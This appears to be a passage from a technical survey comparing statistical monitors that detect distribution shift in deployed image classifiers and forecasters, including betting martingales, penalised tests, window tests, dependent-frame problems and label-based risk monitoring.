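Shaer and colleagues compared the detection delays of their penalised test and the growing pool with a ViT, both at α = 0.05. For each of the 15 corruptions at severity 5, they drew between 100 and 4,000 clean entropies as the reference set and gave the monitor up to 37,500 corrupted images. They repeated this with ten random orderings, for a total of 150 runs per reference size.

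Neither monitor bets during a warm-up of about 50 images, which in this experiment are already corrupted. Shaer and colleagues measure detection time from the end of the warm-up, so their reported times exclude these images, even though the monitors have already learned from them.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* reports a repeat of the experiment with the same kind of classifier and the same settings, but counts from the shift itself. Subtracting the warm-up from those medians gives delays on Shaer and colleagues' clock:

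| Reference images n | Penalised test, all corruptions | Growing pool, all corruptions | Penalised test, digital only | Growing pool, digital only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 43 | 152 | 76.5 |
| 250 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 52.5 |
| 500 | 19 | 26 | 31 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 25 | 26.5 | 35 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 24 | 22.5 | 33.5 |

The medians suggest that Shaer and colleagues' recommended minimum of about 500 reference images comes from the digital corruptions. Across all corruptions, the penalised test has the lower median even with 100 reference images. On digital corruptions, the penalised test takes twice as long as the growing pool with 100 reference images, is equally fast with 250 and is clearly faster with 500.

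The ordering of the tests is more impressive than the size of the lead. At n = 500 and above, the penalised test needs 7 to 10 fewer images to detect a typical severe corruption, which is at most ten seconds for a camera that takes one image a second.

### The runs that never raised an alarm

With 100 reference images, 9 of the penalised test's 150 runs and 4 of the growing pool's runs raised no alarm across all 37,500 corrupted images. All 13 runs were in the digital corruption group.

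In the repeat, brightness caused the trouble at small reference sizes. The two findings are consistent if both experiments count brightness as a digital corruption, although Hendrycks and Dietterich put it under weather. Brightness is also by far the mildest of the 15 corruptions for this kind of network. Bar and colleagues' ViT classified 75.86% of severity-5 brightness images correctly, compared with 84.52% of clean images and 66.39% of images with JPEG compression, the next mildest corruption.

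A displacement of about 0.1 in the mean rank would explain the counts. With 100 reference images and the band failure probability δ = 0.05 used here, the half-width of the band is 0.136. The test then misses the shift unless sampling error raises the mean rank by at least 0.036, which happens for about one reference set in nine, so ten brightness runs should produce about nine misses. With 250 reference images, the half-width falls to 0.086, and the test would still miss the shift with about one reference set in five. In the repeat at that size, the test missed only one to three of 150 runs.

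Brightness is the most informative of the 15 corruptions because it is the only mild one, and the methods differ much more on it. On the other 14, nearly any reasonable monitor raises the alarm within a few dozen images when the shift comes at the start.

### Delays by type of corruption

In the repeat, up to 8,000 clean photographs also came before the corrupted ones. The reference set and the clean phase came from 12,500 held-out photographs, and the corrupted stream was made from the other 37,500, so no photograph appeared in two roles. Each run continued for 2,000 images after the shift.

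The table gives median detection delays, counted from the shift, with 1,000 reference images. The restarting portfolio, which starts a new bettor at every image, has no warm-up. For the best fixed stake, an imaginary bettor bets nothing until the shift and then uses the stake that turns out to earn the most.

| Corruption group | Best fixed stake | Restarting portfolio, t0 = 0 | Restarting portfolio, t0 = 8,000 | Penalised test, t0 = 8,000 | Growing pool, t0 = 8,000 |
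|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 6 | 12 | 31 | 165 | 192.5 |
| Blur | 8.5 | 16.5 | 45 | 220.5 | 241 |
| Noise | 7 | 18 | 54.5 | 250 | 270 |
| Digital | 19 | 27.5 | 130.5 | 425.5 | 390.5 |
| All | 8 | 17 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

Every monitor detects weather corruptions fastest and digital corruptions slowest. Shaer and colleagues say digital corruptions take longer to detect because they affect the entropies more subtly, which leaves less signal after the penalty.

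With 1,000 reference images, no penalised betting factor can exceed 1.84, so reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes at least five images. The best fixed stake took six on weather corruptions, so a better bet could save at most one image there. The restarting portfolio, which has to learn the shift from the incoming images, takes twice as many as the fixed stake.

Every monitor detected the weather corruptions (snow, frost and fog) sooner than blur, even though blur reduced the classifier's accuracy more. Bar and colleagues' ViT classified 43% of blurred images correctly on average, compared with 55% of images with weather corruptions.

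The delays also have a long tail that the medians don't show. After 8,000 clean images, the restarting portfolio's mean delay was 91 images, almost twice its median. Detection was slowest in the digital column of results, where half of the runs took more than 130 images.

### What a long clean phase changes

After 8,000 clean photographs, the restarting portfolio detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images. Neither the penalised test nor the growing pool detected any that quickly.

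Most of the restarting portfolio's own slowdown occurs by t0 = 125. With 1,000 reference images, its median delay rises from 17 images at t0 = 0 to 33 at t0 = 125, and then to 42 at t0 = 1,000. This happens because the bettor that starts after 125 clean images gets only about 1/4,300 of the capital, compared with 37% for the first bettor.

At t0 = 125, the penalised test is the faster of the two, with a median delay of 28 images, because its warm-up falls entirely on clean images and adds no delay, and its learner has not yet seen enough clean data to become slow to adapt. That advantage is gone by t0 = 250. Over the whole range, the delays of the penalised test and the growing pool rise by 24 to 41 images for every 1,000 clean images, depending on the reference size.

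Here are the medians at t0 = 8,000 for all reference sizes, with the share of runs that raised an alarm within 2,000 images of the shift:

| Reference images n | Restarting portfolio | Penalised test | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 114.5 (92%) | 388 (91%) | 250.5 (100%) |
| 250 | 71.5 (95%) | 295.5 (94%) | 272 (100%) |
| 500 | 62 (100%) | 263.5 (100%) | 261 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 50.5 (100%) | 244.5 (100%) | 264 (100%) |
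| 4,000 | 43.5 (100%) | 229 (100%) | 229 (100%) |

With 500 or more reference images, the penalised test and the growing pool detect the shift within about 20 images of each other. A fixed reference set helps little here because, after a long clean phase, shifted images barely contaminate the growing pool. Adding 264 shifted images to a pool of 9,000 clean ones weakens the signal by about 3%. The learner slows both monitors, and they use nearly the same one.

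The first two rows of the table show a problem for anyone with a small reference set. With 100 reference images, the restarting portfolio has the lowest median delay but misses the shift in 8% of runs, and its mean delay is at least 398 images. The growing pool detects the shift in every run, with a mean delay of 297 images. On digital corruptions alone, the median delay is 383.5 images for the growing pool and 1,064.5 for the restarting portfolio.

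The growing pool does well here because it has added 8,000 clean images before the shift. It ranks new images against about 8,100 clean scores without a penalty, while the other two monitors still use the original 100 scores and a band with a half-width of 0.136. Restarting fixes the learner, but it doesn't make shifts masked by the band detectable.

Enlarging the reference set before relying on a fixed one would be sensible. Clean images are easy to score because they need no labels, and the experiment suggests that adding a few hundred matters more than the choice between betting strategies.

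### False alarms on clean photographs

The growing pool's false-alarm rate of 0.10 with 4,000 reference images comes from a single false alarm, at image 392 of the clean phase in one of the ten orderings. All 15 corruptions share an ordering's clean phase, so this false alarm counts in 15 of the 150 runs.

A larger check used clean photographs only, with 100 orderings for each of three reference sizes and streams of 8,500 to 12,400 images:

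| Reference images n | Restarting portfolio | Penalised test | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

All of these are below the permitted 5%. If each ordering has a 2% chance of a false alarm, ten orderings will produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time, so the rate of 0.10 is not a cause for concern.

After a long clean phase on the same streams, the restarting portfolio's median capital was between a third and a little over half of its starting value. The penalised test's median capital ranged from about 0.41 with 100 reference images down to 0.10 with 4,000. As in the simulations, lost capital therefore explains only a small part of the penalised test's late delays.

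### Twenty to fifty reference images on CIFAR-10-C

Kuang and Xia instead tested very small reference sets of 20, 30 or 50 clean images. They used a ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and a stream of 5,000 different images corrupted at severity 5. They again used 15 corruptions with ten random splits each, and the shift always began at the first image. They recorded how many images it took for 80% of the 150 runs to raise an alarm.

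| Monitor | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rank martingale, linear bet | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Predictive rank martingale, linear and dispersion bets | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Penalised test | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The penalised test's results follow from the width of its band. At δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.30 with 20 reference images, 0.25 with 30 and 0.19 with 50. With 20 reference images, a corruption has to move the mean rank from 0.5 to above 0.8 before the test can gain anything. All three sizes are far below the minimum that Shaer and colleagues recommend, so this comparison evaluates their test under conditions where it is known to be weakest.

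With 20 reference images, the predictive rank martingale detects the shift six times as fast as the growing-pool monitor, even though neither incurs a penalty and both signals fade as shifted images accumulate. The predictive martingale's ranks are less noisy, and it also places small bets that the growing-pool monitor does not place.

Splitting the capital between a linear and a dispersion bet delays detection more here than before. With 20 reference images, the split added 43% to the delay, compared with the 23% expected if the capital grew at a steady rate. Growth slows because the predictive signal falls to 44% of its initial strength by the 28th shifted image, so the last part of the climb to the alarm threshold takes longest.

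With 15 equally represented corruptions, a monitor could detect shift in 80% of runs while missing three of the corruptions every time. The result therefore gives little information about detection of mild corruptions such as brightness, which are the ones that are hard to detect with a small reference set.

Kuang and Xia also ran severities 1 to 4 with the same settings and reported the results as detection curves. The mildest of these corruptions can be hard to detect because a small reference set limits the chance of detection. If a corruption has m = 0.045, as estimated above for brightness at severity 1, and scores are normally distributed, the mean score moves by 0.16 standard deviations. At α = 0.05, with the shift present from the start, the chance of detecting it is at most about 30% with 50 reference images and 18% with 20. An 80% chance would require at least 240 reference images.

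### Which results are comparable

The table compares the experiments. All of them use a threshold of 20, and the delays count from the shift and include any warm-up.

| Experiment | Shift | Reference images | Clean images first | Measure | Images to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and colleagues, ResNet50 | ImageNet-C brightness, severity 1 | 12,500 | 0 | estimate from final capital | about 380 |
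| *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, ViT | ImageNet-C, 15 corruptions, severity 5 | 1,000 | 0 | median | restarting 17, penalised 67, growing pool 75 |
| *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, ViT | the same | 1,000 | 8,000 | median | restarting 50.5, penalised 244.5, growing pool 264 |
| Kuang and Xia, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10-C, 15 corruptions, severity 5 | 50 | 0 | 80% of runs | predictive 20, growing pool 40, penalised 94 |

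Methods within the same row can be compared, allowing for the 50 warm-up images in the second row. The two ViT rows can also be compared with each other and with Shaer and colleagues' experiment, which they extend.

The table does not support comparisons between networks, because the images, the classifier and the measure all differ. For example, it does not show that a predictive rank martingale with 50 reference images is about as fast as a restarting portfolio with 1,000, partly because the ImageNet-C rows include no predictive rank martingale. Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C delays, given earlier, were measured differently again, as means over detected shifts at a threshold of 100, with scores other than entropy.

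The false-alarm guarantees also differ. At α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the penalised test and the restarting portfolio have an overall false-alarm bound of 0.0975, while the growing pool and the predictive rank martingale have a bound of 0.05. The penalised test had weak results on CIFAR-10-C despite its looser bound.

The most useful addition to these results would be a direct comparison of the restarting portfolio with the predictive rank martingale on ImageNet-C. The portfolio detects shift faster after long clean phases, but its performance is reduced by the band, which the martingale does not have.

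### If only some of the images are corrupted

Every experiment above corrupts all images after the shift. In practice, a change often affects only part of the stream, such as one of ten cameras or the hours before sunrise. If a randomly chosen fraction p of the images is corrupted, the whole stream's displacement is p × m, and by the 6m² rule the delay grows by a factor of 1/p².

On the ViT, the best fixed stake typically needed eight images to detect the shift. This implies an m of roughly 0.3, assuming the corrupted images' ranks spread evenly over the top of the range. The table uses this value in the delay formula, with α = 0.05.

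| Share of images corrupted | Displacement | Delay, F known exactly | Delay, penalised bet with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 22 images | 44 images |
| 20% | 0.06 | 140 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 560 | not detectable |

These figures assume the best stake from the start, so a real monitor would take longer. With 1,000 reference images, a severe corruption of one image in ten stays inside the band, even though the ViT's accuracy on the corrupted images may have fallen by 30 percentage points or more. If the camera or the hour is known, a separate monitor for each source prevents clean images from other sources from diluting the shift, but it leaves more monitors to protect against false alarms.

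### Detectors that don't bet

An ordinary test on the average rank is the natural alternative to betting. Suppose an engineer knows the exact reference distribution, when the shift began, and that it can only raise the ranks. A single 5% test on about 210 images then detects a shift with m = 0.05 in 80% of cases. A bettor using the best stake for that shift needs about 290 images to raise an alarm in 80% of runs.

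Betting-based detection needs roughly 40% more images than a perfectly timed test, but it lets engineers check for a shift after every image. Engineers can't run a perfectly timed test in practice because they would need to know when the shift began, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need a monitor.

A realistic version tests consecutive windows of recent images. Suppose the monitor must run for 10,000 images with a total false-alarm probability of 5%, and the engineer chooses the window length to suit m = 0.05. Windows of about 450 images then work best, with the 5% divided among the 22 windows that fit. A shift starts halfway through a window on average, so the first window containing only shifted images ends about 675 images after the shift.

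The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can give the same guarantee over 10,000 images with a threshold of 200,000. A single bettor starting at the shift and using the best stake would reach that threshold in about 810 images. The window test is slightly faster in this example, but the example favours it because the test was built for exactly this shift.

For a larger shift, the betting monitor is faster. At m = 0.2, the same window test takes about 340 images on average, because it can only raise an alarm when a window ends. A betting monitor that has learned the right stake needs about 50. Shorter windows would help with large shifts but miss small ones. A betting monitor doesn't require choosing a window length in advance, because its capital carries forward the evidence from earlier images.

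This trade-off may explain why window tests sometimes detect shift faster in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* compares a betting monitor with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a window of scores from text classifiers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the distribution functions of the recent and reference scores. The window test was faster in 8 of 12 cases.

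A test of this kind also reacts to any change in the shape of the distribution, including shifts that leave the mean rank at 1/2, where a linear bet gains nothing. This advantage is unrelated to windows, so a fairer comparison would be with a monitor that splits its capital between a linear bet and a dispersion bet.

Detection speeds are also hard to compare unless the false-alarm rates match. Even with a perfectly known reference distribution, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at 5% per window raises a false alarm about once every 20 clean windows. It therefore needs less evidence to raise an alarm than a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 5%. A fair comparison requires first running both on the same long, clean stream of fresh images and setting their thresholds so that they raise equally many false alarms.

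## Dependent images, changed class frequencies and models that update themselves

The ImageNet-C experiments present different photographs in random order. A deployed camera records the same lorry for several seconds, darker scenes every night and more tractors at harvest time. Every false-alarm bound so far assumes that unshifted images are independent draws from the reference distribution, or at least exchangeable. If this assumption fails, α no longer limits the probability of an alarm.

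### Independence and exchangeability

Images are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property, but dependent images can have it too. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to choose between a sharp scanner and a noisy one, then takes all its reference and later images with that scanner. To someone who doesn't know which scanner was chosen, one noisy image makes another more likely, so the images are dependent, but every order of them is still equally likely.

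Ranking against the growing pool requires only that the reference and incoming images together be exchangeable. Ranking against a known F requires more, because the monitor's bets are fair only if each rank has an expected value of 1/2 given the earlier images. If F describes the average over both scanners, a hospital with the noisy one will keep producing high ranks, and the monitor will keep winning its bets.

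In practice, exchangeability allows little more than independence does. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence works like the hospital example, where one distribution is picked at random and the images are then drawn independently from it. Video frames aren't exchangeable. If a camera films scene A for several frames and then scene B, the order AAAABBBB is likely and ABABABAB is practically impossible, but exchangeability requires the two orders to be equally likely.

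### How repeated frames win money

Suppose each scene produces r identical frames, the scenes are independent, and nothing has shifted. The monitor knows F exactly and splits its capital evenly over all stakes from −2 to 2. If the first scene has rank u, the capital at the end of that scene is

S = ((1 + x)^(r+1) − (1 − x)^(r+1)) / (2x(r + 1)), where x = |2u − 1|.

If a scene lasts 30 frames and every frame has the same unremarkable rank of 0.7, the capital grows to about 1,370 times its starting value, because the portions that bet on high ranks win 30 times on what is really one observation. The table gives the probability that the first scene alone raises a false alarm at α = 0.05.

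| Identical frames per scene | Ranks that raise an alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% |
| 10 | below 0.16 or above 0.84 | 32% |
| 30 | below 0.40 or above 0.60 | 81% |
| 100 | below 0.47 or above 0.53 | 95% |

Dependent images are still a problem when the stake λ is constant. If every image appears twice, the two betting factors multiply to (1 + λ(u − 1/2))², which averages 1 + λ²/12 instead of 1. Real frames are similar rather than identical, so the effect is weaker but has the same cause.

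### What it costs to remove the dependence

The simplest remedy is thinning, or betting only on every k-th frame. This restores the guarantee if frames that far apart are independent. If the ranks of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame, it falls below 0.01 after 44 frames. At m = 0.05 and α = 0.05, a monitor using the best stake needs about 200 bets. Betting on every 44th frame, it would need 8,800 frames, or about five minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

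The monitor could instead bet on every frame and compare u with a prediction based on the previous frame:

b = 1 + λ(u − predicted mean), where the predicted mean is 1/2 + 0.9 × (previous u − 1/2).

After a shift, the prediction removes nine tenths of the displacement but also most of the noise. The growth rate is about 6m²/19, so the alarm takes about 3,800 frames, less than half as many as with thinning. However, the bet is fair only if the prediction is right. If the true correlation is higher than 0.9, some predictable movement remains, and a learner can win money from it just as it can from errors in F.

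Betting on one random frame per scene, as Luo and colleagues did in the flight simulator, requires less knowledge of how the frames depend on each other. A scene's score can also be the average entropy of its frames, if the reference scores are averages over comparable scenes. With either method, the delay is measured in scenes. If a new vehicle passes a traffic camera every ten seconds, 200 bets take 33 minutes.

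This is too slow to stop an accident within a scene, but it can be fast enough for gradual wear. In a laboratory test, Luo and colleagues had a floating robot steer by camera towards a docking target. After each attempt, they covered a little more of the target with a white strip. Their recency monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot failed at attempt 30. Two conformal test martingales raised no alarm before the robot failed. A fleet of robots would shorten the wait, since each robot's attempt counts as a separate scene.

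The reference set needs the same treatment. If the frames within a scene are nearly identical, a thousand frames from 33 scenes contain about as much information as 33 independent images, so at δ = 0.1 the half-width of the confidence band should be 0.21 instead of 0.039.

### Days and seasons

Thinning doesn't remove slow cycles. If a reference set covers a whole year evenly, its ranks are uniform over the year, but the entropies may still be high every night and low every day. A camera that takes one image a second records 43,200 images in a 12-hour night. By the 6m² rule, that is enough for an alarm at α = 0.05 even if night-time ranks average only 0.5034.

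One exact remedy, from Vovk's (2020) *Testing for concept shift online*, is to rank each observation only against earlier ones from the same category. If the observations within each category are exchangeable given the sequence of categories, the ranks are independent and uniform, whatever order the categories come in. Vovk's example is handwriting, where "q" is nearly always followed by "u", but one "a" can still be exchangeable with another.

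The method works with any finite set of categories, so a camera could use the hour and the season. In principle, splitting a growing pool this way loses little power, because by the earlier approximation the total log capital available after a shift is 6m² times the number of clean images, whether they sit in one pool or 24. The penalised test loses more power, since splitting 1,000 reference images over 24 hours leaves about 42 for each hour, with a half-width of 0.19. The images within an hour must still be exchangeable, so a video monitor also needs thinning or scenes.

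### Changed class frequencies

Suppose a camera trap photographs toucans and parrots equally often. Toucans are easier to classify, so their entropies have an average rank of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for parrots. If parrots later make up 70% of the pictures, the average rank rises to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. A monitor with the best stake would raise an alarm after about 310 images, even though the pictures of each bird look the same as before.

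Bar and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy monitor might react in this way and set off unnecessary adaptation. They propose two remedies.

The first is prediction-balanced reservoir sampling. The system keeps a small store of recent images with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class, and the monitor uses images from this store instead of the raw stream. The sampled images only approximate a stream of independent images. The method also depends on the classifier's predictions, which are least reliable when the images have shifted.

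The other remedy is to reweight the reference distribution by the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. In the example, toucans in the reference set get a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and parrots get 1.4, which brings the average rank back to 0.5. Because the weights are unequal, 1,000 reference images are only as informative as about 860 equally weighted ones. As Bar and colleagues point out, the hard part is estimating the ratios without labels, especially if the images change at the same time. Any error in the ratios shifts the average rank, which can make the monitor's betting wealth grow. Bar and colleagues tested neither remedy, and no later test of either appears to have been published.

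If true labels are available, ranking each image within its own class solves the problem exactly. Vovk tried this on the 9,298 scanned digits that Fedorova and colleagues had used. An ordinary conformal test martingale ended above 10^18. The version that ranks within classes, and so responds only to changes in how each digit looks, ended at around 10^10. A third martingale, which bets only on the sequence of classes, ended higher than the ordinary one, so changed class frequencies alone could explain the original result. With other scores, however, the evidence for a change in appearance was much stronger and the evidence for changed frequencies weaker.

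When there are no labels, predicted classes can serve as the categories, but they only partly remove the effect. If 5% of the pictures that the classifier calls toucans are really hornbills, and hornbills become ten times as common, their share of those pictures rises to about 34%, so the mix of pictures within the predicted class changes too.

### A classifier that updates itself

Bar and colleagues monitor a classifier that adjusts itself after each image so that its entropies match the old distribution again. They rank the updated classifier's entropies on new images against the original classifier's entropies on reference images, so their null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same. An alarm could mean that the images have changed, the updates have changed the classifier, or both. If the updates lower the average rank of clean images to 0.47, the monitor can reach a capital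 of 20 after about 560 images even though the camera's surroundings have not changed.

Whether the bets stay fair on unshifted images depends on what changes and how the monitor computes the ranks:

| What changes over time | Are the bets fair? |
|---|---|
| Only the stake, based on past images | yes |
| The classifier, while the reference scores stay the same | not in general |
| The classifier, with new scores for all reference images after each update | yes, apart from the error of a finite reference set, if the updates never use those images |
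| The classifier, while the monitor scores images with a frozen copy of the original | yes |

Rescoring 1,000 reference images after every update adds 1,000 classifications per incoming image, while using a frozen copy adds only one. A growing pool doesn't solve the problem, because Vovk requires that shuffling the observations reorder their scores without changing them, and a classifier that learns after each image gives different scores when the order changes.

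A successful update also hides the shift. In Bar and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs, the stake rose at first, then gradually fell as the classifier adapted. This decline suits a system that uses the bets to guide its updates, but it makes the capital a poor indicator of whether the camera is still damaged.

### Evidence from self-monitored forecasts

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested what happens when a model learns from the same errors that its monitor bets on. They studied forecasts rather than images, using three pretrained models and five public datasets of electrical transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. At each step, a model predicted the next 96 values, and an adapter corrected the forecast using past errors. A conformal test martingale bet on those errors and raised an alarm when its capital reached 20.

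The monitor in Han and colleagues' main system resets its capital and uses only recent scores, so it has no formal guarantee. They therefore also ran the standard version, with a growing pool and no resets. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs on the original records. If the data were exchangeable, the guarantee would limit the expected number of alarms to about 9. The records may contain real changes, so this result alone doesn't prove that the alarms were false.

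Simulations by Han and colleagues isolate shared target values as the cause of the alarms. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts have 95 target values in common, so an unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. The scores of forecasts k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. Han and colleagues simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps with a scorer that was given the true distribution. Depending on the random tie-breaking, 2 or 3 runs raised an alarm when every forecast had fresh noise, and 58 or 59 did when the forecasts shared their target values.

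Han and colleagues prove that using only every 96th score restores the guarantee for this ideal scorer. Thinning also helped a lot on the real records, but the guarantee has not been proved for them. The table gives the share of thinned streams that raised an alarm, over all possible starting points, when the system received the true values immediately. The last column gives the share for streams with the same number of consecutive scores.

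| Scores used | Thinned stream | Consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Every 16th | 23% | 83% |
| Every 48th | 12% | 73% |
| Every 96th | 3% | 63% |

On the weather records, 13% of the streams still raised an alarm at the widest spacing. The electricity scores also had a correlation of 0.29 with scores from a week earlier, which 96-hour spacing doesn't address.

Adaptation can cause false alarms even without overlap. In another simulation with independent errors and no drift, the standard martingale raised an alarm in all 60 runs when the adapter was still learning the size of the noise, and in one run when that estimate stayed fixed. The scores rose gradually as the estimate improved, and the monitor bet on the trend. A longer warm-up removed these alarms in the main system's monitor. On the real records, however, the frozen models' errors also raised alarms in all 45 runs when scored on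 a fixed scale, so alarms there did not require adaptation.

The frozen models' errors were still more useful for detecting a lasting change. When Han and colleagues introduced such a change, the adapter adapted to it within 96 steps. A Shiryaev–Roberts-type detector run on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. The same detector never raised an alarm within 960 steps when run on the adapter's errors.

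The alarm rates don't apply to an image classifier that scores single photographs, because it has no overlapping targets. The mechanism does apply to a classifier that scores overlapping video clips, and the argument for keeping a frozen copy holds for any type of data.

### Alarms that are correct but unwanted

When night falls or parrots become more common, the null hypothesis is no longer true, so an alarm is correct even if the classifier works as well as ever. The level α does not limit such alarms. It also does not limit alarms caused by video frames that depend on each other, because they violate a null hypothesis of independent draws even if the camera and its surroundings are unchanged.

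Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it doesn't substantially reduce the model's performance. In their example, two classes form round clouds of points whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A classifier that draws the line halfway between the centres gets 2.3% of each class wrong, so its accuracy is 97.7% before and after. A conformal test martingale can still raise an alarm, depending on which score it uses. An entropy score might miss this shift, because both classes are equally easy for that classifier.

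Whether the alarm is useful depends on the system. In the flight simulator, nightfall made the aircraft leave the runway, so an early alarm was useful. If a camera's classifier works well at night, the same alarm would be a nuisance every evening.

A stricter α barely helps. If nightfall shifts the ranks by m = 0.05, a monitor with α set to one in a million still raises the alarm after about 920 images, or 15 minutes at one image a second. The operator has to change the null hypothesis instead, for example by ranking night images against night images. If labels are available, the operator can also test directly for a drop in accuracy. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas ignores drops below a chosen tolerance, and one version allows the distribution to keep drifting. That version doesn't use their betting-based bound, which requires every observation to have the same expected loss. It still assumes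 independent observations.

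## What an alarm says about accuracy, cause and response

An alarm from an entropy monitor is evidence that the entropies have changed, but it doesn't measure how many more mistakes the classifier now makes. The size of the capital doesn't measure this either, because any steady shift in the mean rank produces enormous capital if the monitor bets on it for long enough. The mildest brightness corruption raised Bar and colleagues' capital to 10^200, although even severe brightness corruption reduces accuracy relatively little. The operator still has to find out whether accuracy has fallen and what caused the change, and then decide how to respond.

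### Betting on the error rate

When some true labels are available, a monitor can bet directly on the classifier's mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the risk, the average of some bounded loss, has risen by more than a tolerance the user picks in advance. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the error rate.

Labelled images from before deployment give an upper confidence bound on the old error rate. Adding the tolerance gives a limit r, and the monitor then bets that the new error rate is above r:

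b = 1 + λ(loss − r), with λ between 0 and 1/r.

If the new error rate is at most r, every factor averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas write the test in terms of confidence bounds. They run such a bet against every candidate error rate, and the lowest candidate that the bets haven't yet ruled out is a lower bound on the new error rate. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds r. They usually give half of α to the bound on the old error rate and half to the bets.

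Suppose a classifier got 20% of 1,000 labelled clean images wrong. The upper bound is then about 22.5%, and with a tolerance of 5 percentage points the limit r is 27.5%. At α = 0.05, the capital has to reach 40. The table gives the average number of labelled images this takes with the best stake.

| New error rate | Labelled images to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 40% | 100 |
| 30% | 2,400 |
| 26% | probably never |

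An error rate of 26% is above the tolerance, but uncertainty about the old error rate prevents detection of the increase, much as the band prevents the penalised test from detecting mild shifts.

Late labels delay the alarm by as long as they take to arrive. If only some images get labels, those images have to be representative of the full set. For example, if doctors order biopsies only for suspicious scans, the monitor tracks the error rate on suspicious scans, which can change while the overall error rate stays the same.

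When risk drifts over time, the test instead uses a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. After a long period of low error, that average rises slowly. If the error rate is 20% for the first 4,000 images and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 2,400 images to reach 27.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this version on two image datasets. The first was MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a small network on clean digits and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. They then applied motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, or a translation, which moves the digit within the frame. Only translation consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person it looks the least harmful. Five separately trained networks gave the same result.

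On CIFAR-10-C, they monitored a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, designed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time on clean images. The loss was 1 whenever the set missed the true label, and the tolerance was 5 percentage points. Only the most severe of three fog levels consistently triggered an alarm. An entropy monitor would probably react to the milder fog too, because it can detect small changes in brightness.

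A rank-based monitor doesn't test for harm, even when its score uses labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a conformal test martingale with a label-based score on two simulated classes while the share of one class slowly rose. The martingale's capital behaved similarly when the share rose from 10% to 45%, which was harmless to the classifier, and when it rose from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingale measures how much recent data differ from earlier data, and in the harmful case the stream was already bad at the start.

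### Predicting errors when there are no labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error on each image. Putting these predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works badly, because the predictions are usually poor and a change in their average may reflect the predictor's own mistakes.

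Amoukou and colleagues only need the predictor to separate images with high error from the rest. They use labelled reference data to choose one cutoff for the true error and another for the predicted error, so that the monitor flags as many high-error images as possible while at most 20% of its flags are wrong. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of images flagged.

Suppose the predictor flags 12% of reference images as high-error, and a sixth of those flags are wrong, so 2% of all images are wrongly flagged. If the flagged share later rises to 30%, at least 28% of the new images must have high error, provided no more than 2% are wrongly flagged. The monitor subtracts further margins for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the old share of high-error images plus a tolerance.

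The false-alarm guarantee depends on this proviso, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Fog could break it by making the predictor flag pictures that the classifier still gets right. The detector can also fail to raise an alarm when a new kind of damage causes classifier errors that the predictor doesn't flag.

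Their experiments mostly use a more sensitive version, which compares the share of correctly flagged high-error images before and after. Its guarantee covers a narrower claim. If errors move from images the predictor misses to images it catches, this share rises and the monitor can raise an alarm without the classifier making more errors.

They illustrated the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a ResNet50 that does poorly on men with blond hair. A second ResNet50 predicted the first one's errors but explained only 35% of their variance. After about 5,000 images, the stream switched to mostly blond men. The test that tracked average predicted error raised its alarm much later than the same test run on true errors, while the flag-based test's alarm came close to that of its true-error version. This shift changed only how often a known group appeared, so both networks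 had seen such faces before. Corrupted images are harder for the error predictor.

On about 7,300 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the flag-based test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The test based on average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the flag-based test detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. The absence of an alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

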